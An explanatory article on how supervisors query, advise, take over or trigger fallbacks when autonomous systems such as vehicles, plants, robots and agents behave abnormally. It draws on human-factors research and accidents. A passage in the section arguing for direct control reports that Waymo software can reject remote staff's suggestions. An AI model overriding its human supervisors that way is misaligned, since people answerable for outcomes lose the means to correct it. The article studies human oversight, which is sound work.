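# How operators respond to anomalies in autonomous systems: queries, commands and emergency procedures

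## What a supervisor can do once an anomaly is flagged

Driverless cars, uncrewed ships, spacecraft, power plants and software agents mostly run with nobody at the controls, but a supervisor, or operator, is usually responsible for watching them and stepping in. The supervisor may be on site or far away. Sooner or later the system has an anomaly, which is a condition or behavior outside what its designers planned for or what people expect. For example, a pump may overheat, two sensors may disagree, or a robot may halt in front of an obstacle that isn't on its map. Once an alarm or the system itself flags the anomaly, the supervisor can ask what is happening, take the controls, advise the system, or start an emergency procedure prepared beforehand. Each option has advocates among engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together. Their disagreement is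 largely about time and how much a person can know at short notice.

### Supervisory control

The standard description of the supervisor's role goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) used the term "supervisory control" for everything a person does when dealing, through a computer, with a complex and partly automatic process. In the strict sense, the computer closes the control loop by sensing, acting and correcting itself without waiting for the person, who sets the starting conditions and adjusts them now and then. They compared the person to a manager with a competent staff.

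Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer what to do (the 1984 text uses "instructing"), monitors the execution, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better next time. The supervisor continually makes small adjustments as part of monitoring. After intervening, the supervisor returns to teaching, while learning informs planning over much longer intervals.

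A flagged anomaly calls for the fourth function, intervening. Sheridan and Hennessy define this as breaking into the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, handle a fault by hand, or carry out repairs. Their definition is a little narrow, since a supervisor may want to find out what is wrong before intervening. In a later list, published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), Sheridan made diagnosis a separate function between monitoring and intervening. The response to an anomaly includes both diagnosis and intervention.

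Researchers still use Sheridan's scheme, though he drew it up for older machines. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) started from it in *The Work Behind Delegation*, where they observed 19 experienced developers supervising coding agents, AI programs that plan and change software largely by themselves. They ended with seven stages, including a separate one for manual fixes. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) kept the five functions but argued that supervision of such agents must rely less on monitoring, which people do badly over long periods, and more on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Planning includes setting the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to a person. A supervisor's options for intervening therefore depend a good deal on earlier planning.

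### From the alert back to normal operation

*Alarm initiated activities* (Stanton, 1994) illustrates the stages of an intervention with an example from manufacturing. A tank is filling from a storage vessel through a pipe fitted with a valve and a pump. The operator is busy with equipment further along the process when an alarm sounds to alert them. They notice it and press a key to acknowledge it. The pump has overheated, but the alarm gives no cause. To understand the problem, the operator has to work out whether the pump is faulty, the vessel is empty, the pipe is blocked or leaking, or the valve is still shut. They might then respond by opening the valve. They check the pump from time to time to see whether the remedy worked, and once the alarm clears, they reset it and return to normal operation.

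According to Stanton, control-desk engineers in practice typically decide quickly whether to ignore an alarm, monitor it, deal with it superficially or investigate it properly. Even when they suspect that an alarm needs investigation, they may first try to correct and cancel it to see what happens. They look for the cause only if the alarm does not clear. In Stanton's model, this need to investigate separates critical incidents from routine ones.

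Acting without a diagnosis is not always a mistake. An operator who stops the pump protects it without knowing what was wrong. Stanton accepted that this might be as good an outcome as opening the valve, since the operator could then fill the tank through another pipe. But this works because a stopped pump does no harm, and there is no equivalent option in an aircraft.

### Four responses

A query is a question the supervisor asks the system about its state, reasons or intentions. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency, each team sent robots to explore underground spaces with one person supervising them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes how the winning team's supervisor watched a map of every robot's position and mode of operation, and selected a robot to request its camera streams or sensor data. These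 requests gave the supervisor more information without taking control of the robot's movements.

Direct control means that the supervisor steers, brakes or otherwise moves the system moment by moment. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes another team's 60-minute final run, in which the supervisor steered by hand only to launch four robots and on five later occasions. Those few interventions were crucial to how much the robots explored and to the result. A supervisor can also override the system without steering it, by issuing a command that takes priority over the system's own decision. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reopens the doors.

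A supervisor can advise the system, supplying something it lacks while it continues to control itself. When the supervisor is at a distance, this is called remote assistance. *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in a shopping mall where several robots planned their own speech, gestures and movements among passers-by, and a human operator occasionally provided sensor input. The operator had to take direct control only in rare cases, for instance when a customer asked something unexpected or an obstacle missing from the robot's model blocked its path.

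The remaining response is a procedure prepared in advance. In many systems, this is a fallback, a restricted mode or manoeuvre that the system enters when it cannot continue normally. Nuclear reactors have had such procedures for decades. In Sheridan and Hennessy's description, extreme abnormalities electronically trigger the insertion of boron rods and the injection of high-pressure coolant. The human supervisor takes the follow-up actions and handles less threatening failures entirely.

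Supervisors often combine these responses. The mall operator moved from advice to direct control when advice was not enough. The underground supervisor three times ordered a robot to return home while also steering it by hand through fog. A reactor's safeguards act first and people take over afterwards. People disagree about which response should come first, and which one designers should rely on when there is no time for the others, but hardly anyone disputes that a supervisor should have more than one. The choice affects what designers build. A design that relies on queries needs a display that gives a usable answer quickly, while one that relies on direct control needs a dependable link and a practised operator. Advice requires a system that can carry on safely while it waits for help, and a prepared procedure depends on how well its writer foresaw the problem.

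### The time budget

All four responses draw on the same limited stock of time. The time budget is the interval between the onset of the anomaly and the point at which harm can no longer be prevented, and a response succeeds only if

detection + noticing + understanding + action < time to harm.

The right-hand side ends before the accident. For a car heading towards a wall, it ends when the car is too close to stop in time.

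In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed ferry develops a steering fault and begins to drift towards a pier, and after 30 seconds no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. The system takes 2 seconds to detect the fault, and the supervisor takes 3 to notice the alert, 15 to understand it and 5 to act, which leaves 5 seconds to spare. If the supervisor first queries the ferry, and asking and reading the answer takes 10 seconds, the total rises from 25 seconds to 35 and the ferry hits the pier, unless the answer shortens the 15 seconds of understanding by more than 5 seconds. If it saves 10 seconds, the supervisor acts on better information with no added delay. In general, there is time for a query when the time it takes, minus the time it saves, is less than the spare time.

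The same arithmetic applies to the other responses. A fallback that the ferry starts by itself when it detects the fault removes the time for noticing and understanding from the sum, 18 seconds in this case, but also removes the supervisor's judgement. A fallback that only slows the ferry leaves that sum unchanged and lengthens the time to harm. A real supervisor seldom knows how many seconds are left, and how fast people can take over has to be measured.

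The Ladbroke Grove rail crash shows how little time a supervisor may have to respond to an alarm. On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal and collided with a high-speed train at a combined speed of 130 miles per hour, killing 31 people. *Modelling of human alarm handling response times* (Stanton and Baber, 2008) gives the log from the signaller's workstation. The alarm for the wrongly occupied track came at 08:08:29, 21 seconds before the collision at 08:08:50. Because trains need distance to stop, the time for a useful response was even shorter. The signaller responded after 18 seconds. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, criticised the delay but conceded that a quicker response could not have prevented the crash.

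Hearing an alarm and pressing a button to cancel it takes perhaps 3 or 4 seconds. The signaller's experience helps explain the rest of the 18 seconds. Typically, only 1% of alarms required him to act. In every similar incident he had handled, the train had stopped within the safe distance beyond the signal, and he watched the screen expecting this one to do the same. Stanton and Baber estimated the response time at 17 seconds using general data on emergencies across several industries, and at 19 seconds using a step-by-step model of his task. They concluded that his response was reasonable. However, they knew the actual time when they built the models, and a reasonable response can still be too slow to stop the trains in time.

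### Out of the loop

In the ferry example, understanding takes up more than half of the total, and there is good reason to expect it to be the largest item in practice. The supervisor needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Someone who has been watching a machine steer may have little of this, whereas someone who has been steering already has most of it. Researchers call this handicap the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force whose work on situation awareness is the best known in the field, divides it into difficulty detecting that the system has failed and difficulty understanding what state it is in. Both increase the left-hand side of the inequality.

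Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do an automated navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions), then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working on the information to passively receiving it. How much control people kept while using the system also made a considerable difference.

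Twelve years earlier, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had explained why this handicap affects people at the worst moment. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the rare and difficult cases that nobody could work out how to automate. The automation also takes away the everyday practice that would have prepared the operator for those cases. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target instead of bringing it there smoothly. Knowledge of the process is also hard to recall without frequent use. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must act quickly on an alarm has had no time to do this and can only decide on minimal information.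 Closer monitoring does not solve the problem, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own in this short paper but argued from other people's studies, mostly of process plants and flight decks. Work by Wickens and Kessel (1981), summarised by Stanton, complicates her argument. They noted that a person in manual control keeps an up-to-date mental model of the system but has to control it and look for faults at once, whereas a person watching an automatic system only has to look for faults. Which of them does better depends on workload, so taking people out of the loop need not always slow them down, though her point about lost practice still stands. Her diagnosis has otherwise held up well. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds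 it still pertinent to AI and adds new difficulties, including that people struggle to understand AI systems and recognise their limits.

Her advice depended on how fast the failure unfolds. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can run safely on its own for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. In intermediate cases, an operator can "buy time" with manual responses practised on a realistic simulator until they need little thought. Operators need training for all this, and those who run the most reliable systems may need the most, because they get so little practice on the job. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The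 ironies of 'human factors'*, apply her argument to the profession's standard remedies, including training and procedures, which they argue can also enlarge the problem they are supposed to solve.

### Ranking alerts by urgency

Designers can save the supervisor time by making each alert show how urgent it is. A rule from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), sorts cockpit alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon it must act. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution also requires immediate awareness, but the response can come later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013) calls for warnings and cautions to reach the crew through at least two senses, and for each of the two master alerts to have a distinct tone. Process plants also require an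 alarm to have a defined operator response. Nicholas Sands, who co-chairs the committee for an industry standard on alarms, stresses this requirement in Control Global's *A step-by-step approach to managing alarms*.

The ranking affects which response a supervisor chooses, because a caution leaves time to query the system and a warning may not. The ranking fails when alarms of different urgency sound the same. In the signaller's control room, four colour-coded categories of alarm shared one "tweet", and he had to search a screen to find out which kind had arrived. Ranking also helps less with true anomalies than with known faults, because designers assign urgency in advance and can do so only for conditions they have thought of. The alarm at Ladbroke Grove also sounded when carriages were being moved into a siding or a driver had braked slightly late, so the signaller had to look further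 or wait to tell a runaway train from either of these.

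## The case for questioning the system before acting

An alert usually marks a symptom, and the same symptom can have causes that need different responses. Suppose an underwater vehicle is travelling on a heading of 2 degrees and its compass suddenly reads 35. If a current has turned the vehicle, the supervisor should steer it back. But if a nearby steel structure has disturbed the compass, the vehicle is still on course, and steering until the compass reads 2 will turn it 33 degrees off course, perhaps into the structure.

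The case for querying first is that a command based on a wrong diagnosis can turn a fault into an accident, whereas a question leaves the system as it was. If there is time, the supervisor should therefore find out what the system senses, what it is doing, why, and what it will do next before giving an order. The answers may show that nothing is wrong and that the supervisor should leave the system alone.

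### Six kinds of query

Supervisors need answers to six kinds of question, and each places a different demand on the interface.

| Query | Example | What the interface must show |
|---|---|---|
| State | What do the sensors read, and what is the vehicle doing? | Raw readings beside the system's interpretation of them |
| History | What happened before the alert? | A timeline of events, with planned actions beside those carried out |
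| Reason | Why did it stop? | The evidence and the goal or rule behind the decision |
| Prediction | What will it do next? | The planned path, the expected result and the time left |
| What if | What happens if I shut this pump down? | A simulated result, clearly labelled as a simulation |
| Confidence | How sure is the diagnosis? | A probability or ranking, with the rival explanations |

A screen should show readings beside their interpretation, because either can be wrong while the other is right. The supervisor may have to overturn a conclusion such as "strong current", and needs evidence such as "Compass 35, expected 2" to check it against.

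Operators who have been away need a system's history most. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) describes software that ran water recycling at NASA's Johnson Space Center for a year, while an engineer checked on it three or four times a day. Since nobody was watching most of the time, the software had to record and summarise passing events. The engineers needed to compare planned actions with completed ones and intended effects with actual ones. They also needed to see which anomalies the software had diagnosed and how it had responded, with parts identified by familiar names such as "blower valve" instead of "v0102". These requirements came from running the system, not from an experiment comparing displays.

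A prediction should include how much time is left before harm begins. The system can easily measure how long a vehicle has stood still, but it can only estimate the time left, and the supervisor needs to know both.

What-if queries let a supervisor try out a command or a failure on a model. NASA's Advanced Caution and Warning System, which suggests likely causes of a fault and procedures for handling it, offered such queries for the electrical power supply of a prototype space habitat. Wu and Vera (2019) report in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* that flight controllers noted a lower workload and crew members noted better situation awareness. But such a tool can only help with problems its designers anticipated, and Wu and Vera warn that people tend to trust imperfect aids too much.

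The evidence that it helps to ask an automated system how confident it is in its advice is weak. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people were no more accurate in accepting or rejecting advice when they could see whether the automation was somewhat or highly confident in it. Showing them more of the reasoning behind the advice did improve their accuracy. One possible explanation is that people can learn from a confidence level that the advice may be wrong, but not where the mistake is.

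### The three levels of transparency

Researchers often sort this information using the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues built on Endsley's account of situation awareness. In their usage, transparency is the quality of an interface that helps an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. A review, *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, sets out the model's three levels:

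- Level 1 supports perception. It covers the agent's current state, goals, plans and progress.
- Level 2 supports comprehension. It covers the reasoning behind the agent's behaviour, and its limitations.
- Level 3 supports projection. It covers predictions and the probability of success or failure, based on past performance.

For the underwater vehicle, a Level 1 display might show the heading, the destination and how much of the survey is complete. Level 2 would add that the vehicle is turning because its compass disagrees with its planned course. Level 3 would add that the vehicle will leave the survey area in four minutes if it keeps turning.

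The model covers state, reason and prediction well. It covers history less well, mainly as a basis for predictions, and has no separate category for what-if questions. It also sorts information by subject, not accuracy, so a display could satisfy all three levels while describing the fault incorrectly.

Experiments seldom show which level of transparency produces a benefit. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. All 17 compared less information with more, typically by adding one layer on top of another, and eight used the SAT model. When a display with reasons and predictions does better than one with neither, either addition could be responsible.

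### Fixed displays, drill-down screens and conversation

A fixed display shows information before the supervisor asks for it. This saves time and helps people who don't know what to ask, but it also fills the screen with information they may not need. The best evidence comes from experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators, which van de Merwe and colleagues summarise. Operators responded faster to disturbances and reported lower workload when information about automatic activity appeared next to the relevant components, along with some additional displays and spoken messages. Separate displays for automation that ran the whole plant brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer process deviations. The position of the information may explain the difference, but the automation was different too.

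Drill-down screens hide detail until the supervisor opens it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, expected that people who chose to see more information would study it more carefully. In two experiments, participants picked the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with advice from an automated aid. When they could choose how much of the aid's reasoning to see, they asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often on missions they found difficult. Their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They also did not ask for the fuller display more often when a wrong choice would cost them more money, which is a bad sign for designs that rely on supervisors to look deeper when the stakes are high.

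Supervisors who can ask a system questions don't need to know where to look for the answers. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) added a chat window called MIRIAM to the map and status table used to supervise autonomous underwater vehicles. Supervisors could type questions about a vehicle's position, objectives, past activities, faults and expected time of completion, and MIRIAM also gave warnings without being asked. Sixteen engineers who had worked on the original software watched a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The researchers paused it to ask them eight questions, such as whether the battery would last until the vehicle reached its recovery point.

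The engineers took a median of six answers from the chat and four from the map and table, with some answers drawn from both. This surprised the researchers, since the engineers had helped develop the map. Those who relied more on chat also answered more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for how strongly each person preferred spatial information. However, everyone had access to the chat, so the study can't show that it improved their awareness. MIRIAM responded appropriately to about 79% of what the engineers typed, including misspellings and questions outside its scope. One engineer complained that it reported a "general electric fault" but could not explain what that was.

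These results suggest that the screen should always show the current state and the time left, because a supervisor needs both at every alert and typing a question takes seconds. They also suggest that conversation is better suited to questions that designers did not expect, as long as the system can detect when it has no answer.

### Diagnosis when the experts are far away

Diagnosing an anomaly in spaceflight can take a lot of work. When one occurs on the International Space Station, more than 80 experts in 22 disciplines are ready to respond from the ground, according to McTigue, Parisi and colleagues in *Extreme Problem Solving*. They often use data that the crew cannot see. On a voyage to Mars, about four astronauts would have to start this work themselves, because a radio signal can take up to 22 minutes each way and an answer from Earth could arrive 44 minutes after the question.

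Wu and Vera describe a framework for anomaly response that NASA used to work out what such a crew would need. They focus on anomalies that fall between emergencies, which have established procedures, and slow problems that can wait for advice from Earth. The steps are to detect the anomaly, diagnose it, find and evaluate a solution, carry it out and check that it worked, and record what happened. The framework also covers the data, knowledge and analysis the crew will need for each step.

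Diagnosis follows a scheme from Davis and Hamscher (1988). The troubleshooter reasons back from the symptom to possible causes, tests whether each accounts for all the observations, and then looks for a way to distinguish those that remain. For the underwater vehicle, the possible causes might be a current, a failed thruster, a magnetic disturbance or a broken compass. If the camera shows that the vehicle has not turned, the supervisor can rule out the current and the thruster. Moving the vehicle a few metres away from the steel and checking whether the compass recovers would help distinguish a magnetic disturbance from a broken compass. This test requires a small command, so querying and acting are not always separate.

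In the framework, diagnosis and response also happen in parallel. While some people look for the cause, others carry out "contingency management", which means choosing or changing a plan, considering what could go wrong and, if necessary, putting the vehicle into a safe state. Each new finding about the cause changes the options. During a spacewalk on 16 July 2013, about 1.4 litres of water leaked into an astronaut's helmet and threatened his breathing. The spacewalk had to end before anyone could explain the leak.

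Two other faults on the station, in a cooling valve and in equipment that removes carbon dioxide, took between two weeks and two months to resolve. Mission control still started work on both immediately, to find out how fast the problem was developing and the worst that could happen next. NASA's practice therefore supports asking questions early, but not postponing every action until the diagnosis is complete. When a fault is getting worse, the supervisor first needs to know how much time is left, and then what caused the fault.

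### A diagnosis by conversation

The compass fault comes from *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, in which Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025) describe a system called AURA. AURA runs a simulation of the vehicle (a "digital twin") alongside the real one and gives both the same commands. It raises an alert when the real vehicle's behavior differs from the twin's by more than the normal variation. One language model then describes the numerical differences in words, and a larger one discusses possible causes with the operator. The larger model cannot move the vehicle, so the operator decides on any action.

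When the compass fault first occurs, AURA has no earlier cases to use. The description gives only the observed heading of 35 degrees and the expected heading of 2. The larger model searches a set of technical manuals and engineering forums, ranks the possible causes, and presents the most likely one with its supporting evidence. The operator can then challenge an assumption, ask about another cause, or add information that the sensors lack, such as a nearby steel structure. The exchange continues until the operator confirms a diagnosis, which in this example is magnetic interference. AURA stores the confirmed case with the original readings.

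When a similar fault occurs later, AURA retrieves the stored case and describes the new fault more specifically from the start. It identifies the compass reading as a large deviation, matches the pattern to earlier cases of magnetic interference, and lists poor calibration and nearby metal as possible causes. In principle, the operator only has to check whether this explanation fits and confirm it.

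The researchers tested AURA on a small tethered vehicle in a water tank, where they pushed it or obstructed its movements. They ran the evaluation five times for each of three types of anomaly. When AURA's memory was empty, the operator and AURA needed an average of 6.2 conversational turns to agree on a cause. When it held five earlier cases, they needed 1.8. An expert's rating of how specific AURA's descriptions were rose from 2.7 to 4.8 out of 5.

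This was a small proof of concept, and the comparison favours the system with stored cases. Both conditions used the same test anomalies, so anyone who took part in both would already have known the causes the second time. A single expert gave the ratings, and the definition of a score of 3 included using stored cases, which a system with an empty memory cannot do. The researchers counted turns rather than measuring time, so it is unclear how much time AURA would save a supervisor.

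### Explaining robot failures to non-experts

A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence about what an explanation should contain. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed people a simulated robot that was supposed to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter but stopped partway. The failure had six possible causes, including a hidden object, an object out of reach and a fault in the robot's controller. Participants had to identify the cause and choose a solution.

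The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who made no mistakes in the opening round, since they were probably not novices. The remaining 70 saw six failures without an explanation and then twelve more under one of five conditions. One group still received no explanation. The other four groups learned which action had failed ("Robot could not find the object"), and three of them also learned the reason (the object was hidden from view), the last action the robot had completed, or both.

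Giving the reason for a failure made the clearest difference. People who were told the reason improved more at identifying causes than people who received no explanation or learned only which action had failed. They also improved more at choosing solutions than people who received no explanation. Learning the robot's last completed action helped people identify causes too, though its effect on choosing solutions was less certain. Explanations that gave both the reason and the last completed action were especially useful for faults inside the robot, which people could not see by looking at the scene. A message such as "grasp failed" is therefore a poor answer to a query, because it repeats the symptom.

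Das and colleagues then trained a model to write explanations with both elements and tested it in a simulated office with 45 new recruits, of whom they kept 41. The model's explanations helped people identify causes about as well as the researchers' own explanations did. People also chose solutions better with the model's explanations than with none, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Das and colleagues concluded that the model's explanations and their own were equally effective, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a real difference. The researchers had also picked the model from ten candidates because it performed best on the same office failures. Each failure had one cause and one solution, both known in advance, which made it easier to diagnose than a true anomaly.

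### Transparency for supervisors of several vehicles

A supervisor of several vehicles often has to accept or reject a proposal from the automation. In Tatasciore and colleagues' task, an automated "Recommender" recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles after weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle. It was right 80% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the Recommender gave to each factor. The fuller display also showed how it had scored the vehicles and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

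Most of the evidence suggests that fuller information improves accuracy. Van de Merwe and colleagues found several experiments in which it helped people accept more good proposals or reject more bad ones. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* left out the most basic display because it had consistently done badly in earlier work. But the fuller display did not improve accuracy in the two experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. A benefit appeared when they combined these results with their earlier ones, so the effect is probably real but too small or variable to show up every time. Fuller information was also less helpful to people who only had to monitor the automation.

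More information does not necessarily slow people down. In the 2025 experiments, participants decided faster with the fuller display even though it gave them more to read, perhaps because it left them less to compare themselves. Other experiments had mixed results, and in one, people took longer to respond to proposed plans. None of these tasks involved a vehicle heading for a pier, so the experiments show that a good display can shorten a decision, but not that a supervisor in that situation would have time to make one.

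Only two experiments in the review recorded an increase in workload. In one, people looked at the displays for longer, and in the other they apparently found the extra text tiring. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. But 12 of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task, often students, and some samples were as small as ten.

Misplaced trust is harder to rule out. An explanation may encourage people to accept advice whether or not the advice is correct, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite several experiments in which fuller displays did not help people reject bad advice, or made them worse at it. However, *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones, in which trust that came from transparency led to more correct rejections,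 while trust that came from the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more. Average accuracy can hide misplaced trust. If advice is right 80% of the time, people who always accept it will also be right 80% of the time, but they will miss every error.

Removing the recommendation and leaving people to study the information may not improve their decisions. In Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues' *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, participants seemed to examine the additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

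### When an expected alert is missing

Explanations can also prevent unnecessary commands. In an experiment reported in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people watched videos from simulated fleets of three to nine automated vehicles and called for a remote driver when one seemed to be stuck. A green border around a video meant the vehicle was moving. An amber border appeared after the vehicle had been stationary for ten seconds and meant the stop was probably temporary, while a red border meant it might be permanent. A timer showed how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a text message gave the reason.

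In each 15-minute session, Bogg and Birrell withheld the amber alert during one vehicle's final stop. Without the alert, people called for a driver more often, both in situations designed to prompt a call and in those where the vehicle needed no help. The researchers had expected people to miss vehicles that needed help. Bogg and Birrell think an unexplained stop creates pressure to do something, and that the alert relieved this pressure by suggesting that the vehicle was "aware" of its situation.

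People may instead have called for help, reasonably, because the information they saw was contradictory. The border presumably stayed green, indicating a moving vehicle, while the timer and video showed a stationary one. The missing alert also always came at a vehicle's last stop, when people may have behaved differently for other reasons. The experiment is better evidence about removing a message people have learned to expect than about alerts in general.

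The other results also suggest that messages influenced participants' decisions. When a vehicle's message requested help, participants helped 92% of the time, and when it did not, they left the vehicle alone 94% of the time. More than half of the unnecessary calls came while passengers were getting in or out. These stops were long, and participants couldn't see what the passengers were doing. Some asked for a camera inside the vehicle or more updates, which would have let them check before intervening.

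But the amber alert also reduced calls in situations where a vehicle might have needed a driver. A message that reassures supervisors will do so even when it is wrong. Bogg and Birrell suggest confirming when a vehicle is operating as expected and showing no message when the system is unsure. However, a broken link or a crashed program also produces no message, so supervisors could not tell these failures from uncertainty. A "reason unknown" message would avoid this ambiguity and still prompt them to look more closely.

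### When the explanation is wrong

The most serious objection to querying is that the system being questioned may be the one at fault. A disturbed compass can affect both the vehicle's course and its explanation for that course. A language model adds another risk because its explanations can be fluent but false. The model that Das and colleagues trained produced exactly the right phrase about 82% of the time on average. Its errors included attributing a failure to an object being too far away when the robot's controller had failed. An operator who believed this would move the object and leave the controller fault in place.

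Learning from past cases can make such errors last. AURA stores only diagnoses that an operator has confirmed, and Buchholz and colleagues argue that no single wrong entry can dominate later ones because the system retrieves cases by similarity. That may be true of a large collection, but their experiment had only one or two stored cases for each type of anomaly. One mistaken diagnosis could then shape the next description of a similar fault, and the operator would see it as already verified by a person.

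Advocates of querying can reply that the interface should show evidence that does not depend on the system's reasoning, such as a camera image, a reading from another sensor, or the twin's expected behaviour. In the vehicle-selection task, for example, when the Recommender failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its calculation but still appeared on the map. Anyone who compared the two could find the mistake.

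People often don't compare what a system is doing with what it is expected to do. Designers can do part of this for them, for example by placing the observed and expected headings side by side and highlighting the difference. A supervisor in a hurry is more likely to notice a disagreement already on the screen than one that takes several steps to find.

The evidence must also be independent. AURA gradually adjusts the difference it treats as normal between the vehicle and its twin, so that slow changes in currents do not set off alerts. It does this only while an operator judges the vehicle to be working properly, but a fault that develops slowly enough could escape the operator's notice too and become part of what AURA treats as normal. Adding a second sensor of the same kind may not help. Two compasses next to the same steel structure can agree and both be wrong. A gyroscope would be a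 better check, because it measures turning without using the Earth's magnetic field.

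## The case for taking direct control

Suppose the supervisor of the underwater vehicle has checked the compass against a gyroscope and found that the compass is wrong. The vehicle is still steering by it, and asking more questions won't change that. The supervisor can watch the camera feed and steer the vehicle away from the steel by hand.

Engineers test a system within certain limits, and an anomaly suggests that it may have left them. Beyond those limits, nobody has shown that its decisions are sound, including those about whether it needs help and whose help to accept. A supervisor who can only make suggestions still depends on those decisions. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the driverless taxi company Waymo said that its software can reject suggestions from remote staff. This is useful when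 the software is right and the person is wrong, but it leaves the person no remedy when the software is wrong. Advocates of direct control conclude that a person who has to answer for the outcome needs a means of control that the system cannot override.

People need to do better than the machine only when they choose to take over, even if they are worse drivers or pilots overall. But supervisors sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong, as people did in Bogg and Birrell's experiment, and transferring control can itself cause an accident. Much of the case therefore depends on how well designers handle the transfer.

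### The steps of a transfer

A careful transfer of control has six steps:

1. Request: the supervisor asks for control of a particular vehicle, or of one part of a plant.
2. Check: the supervisor or the software compares the supervisor's controls with what the system is doing, and corrects any mismatch.
3. Transfer: commands from the new control position take effect, and commands from the old one stop doing so.
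4. Confirmation: both positions show who has control, and the supervisor sees that the system responds.
5. Lock: the software blocks conflicting commands from other people and from the automation.
6. Return: the supervisor restores any settings changed for the intervention and hands control back, which ends the lock.

Supervisors in a hurry are likely to skip the check, because it delays the action they want to take and usually finds nothing wrong.

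### Matching the controls

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a transfer of control that includes this check. A robot arm tightens the bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes, a job that maintenance robots do in scientific facilities too hazardous for people. The operator approves the result of each step before the arm begins the next. If something goes wrong, the operator can take over with a stylus that moves the arm and pushes back when the tool touches something.

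When the operator decides to take over, the software stops the arm and puts it in a safe state. The stylus may be pointing in a different direction from the tool, so connecting the two immediately would command a sudden movement. The operator therefore turns the stylus to match the tool's direction, with help from the screen, before engaging it. The arm's controller also discards any commanded position that is too far from the current one.

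In 20 trials, an experienced operator gained effective control of the arm between 3 and 10 seconds after stopping it. The same person performed every trial, over a local network with very little delay, so other people would probably take longer. Pagliara and colleagues considered having the stylus align itself, which would save time but require better hardware and add another component that could fail.

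The operator completed the tightening in 19 of the 20 trials. In the other, the arm collided with itself. The screen showed the arm's whole posture, but the operator hadn't noticed the problem.

The operator can take up to ten seconds for alignment because a stationary arm does no harm. The drifting ferry from the earlier example had only five seconds, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. On such vehicles, the controls have to match before anyone needs them, or the software has to prevent a mismatch from taking effect.

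### The Nogales crash

At about 3:50 a.m. on 25 April 2006, an uncrewed Predator B aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while on patrol for US Customs and Border Protection. Its crew worked in a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. Normally, a pilot flew the aircraft from one while a second person, typically a Border Patrol agent, operated its camera from the other.

Either console could fly the aircraft, and their levers looked the same. But according to Aviation Accident Summaries, a lever's function could depend on which console was in control. When the first console was flying the aircraft, pushing its "condition lever" forward opened the engine's fuel valve. The matching lever on the camera operator's console controlled the fuel only if that console took over the flying.

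The pilot's console locked up, and the pilot switched control to a second console without using the checklist. The second console's controls did not match the state of the aircraft, so the switch closed the fuel valve and the engine lost power. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) records that the aircraft came down within 100 yards of a house, but nobody on the ground was hurt.

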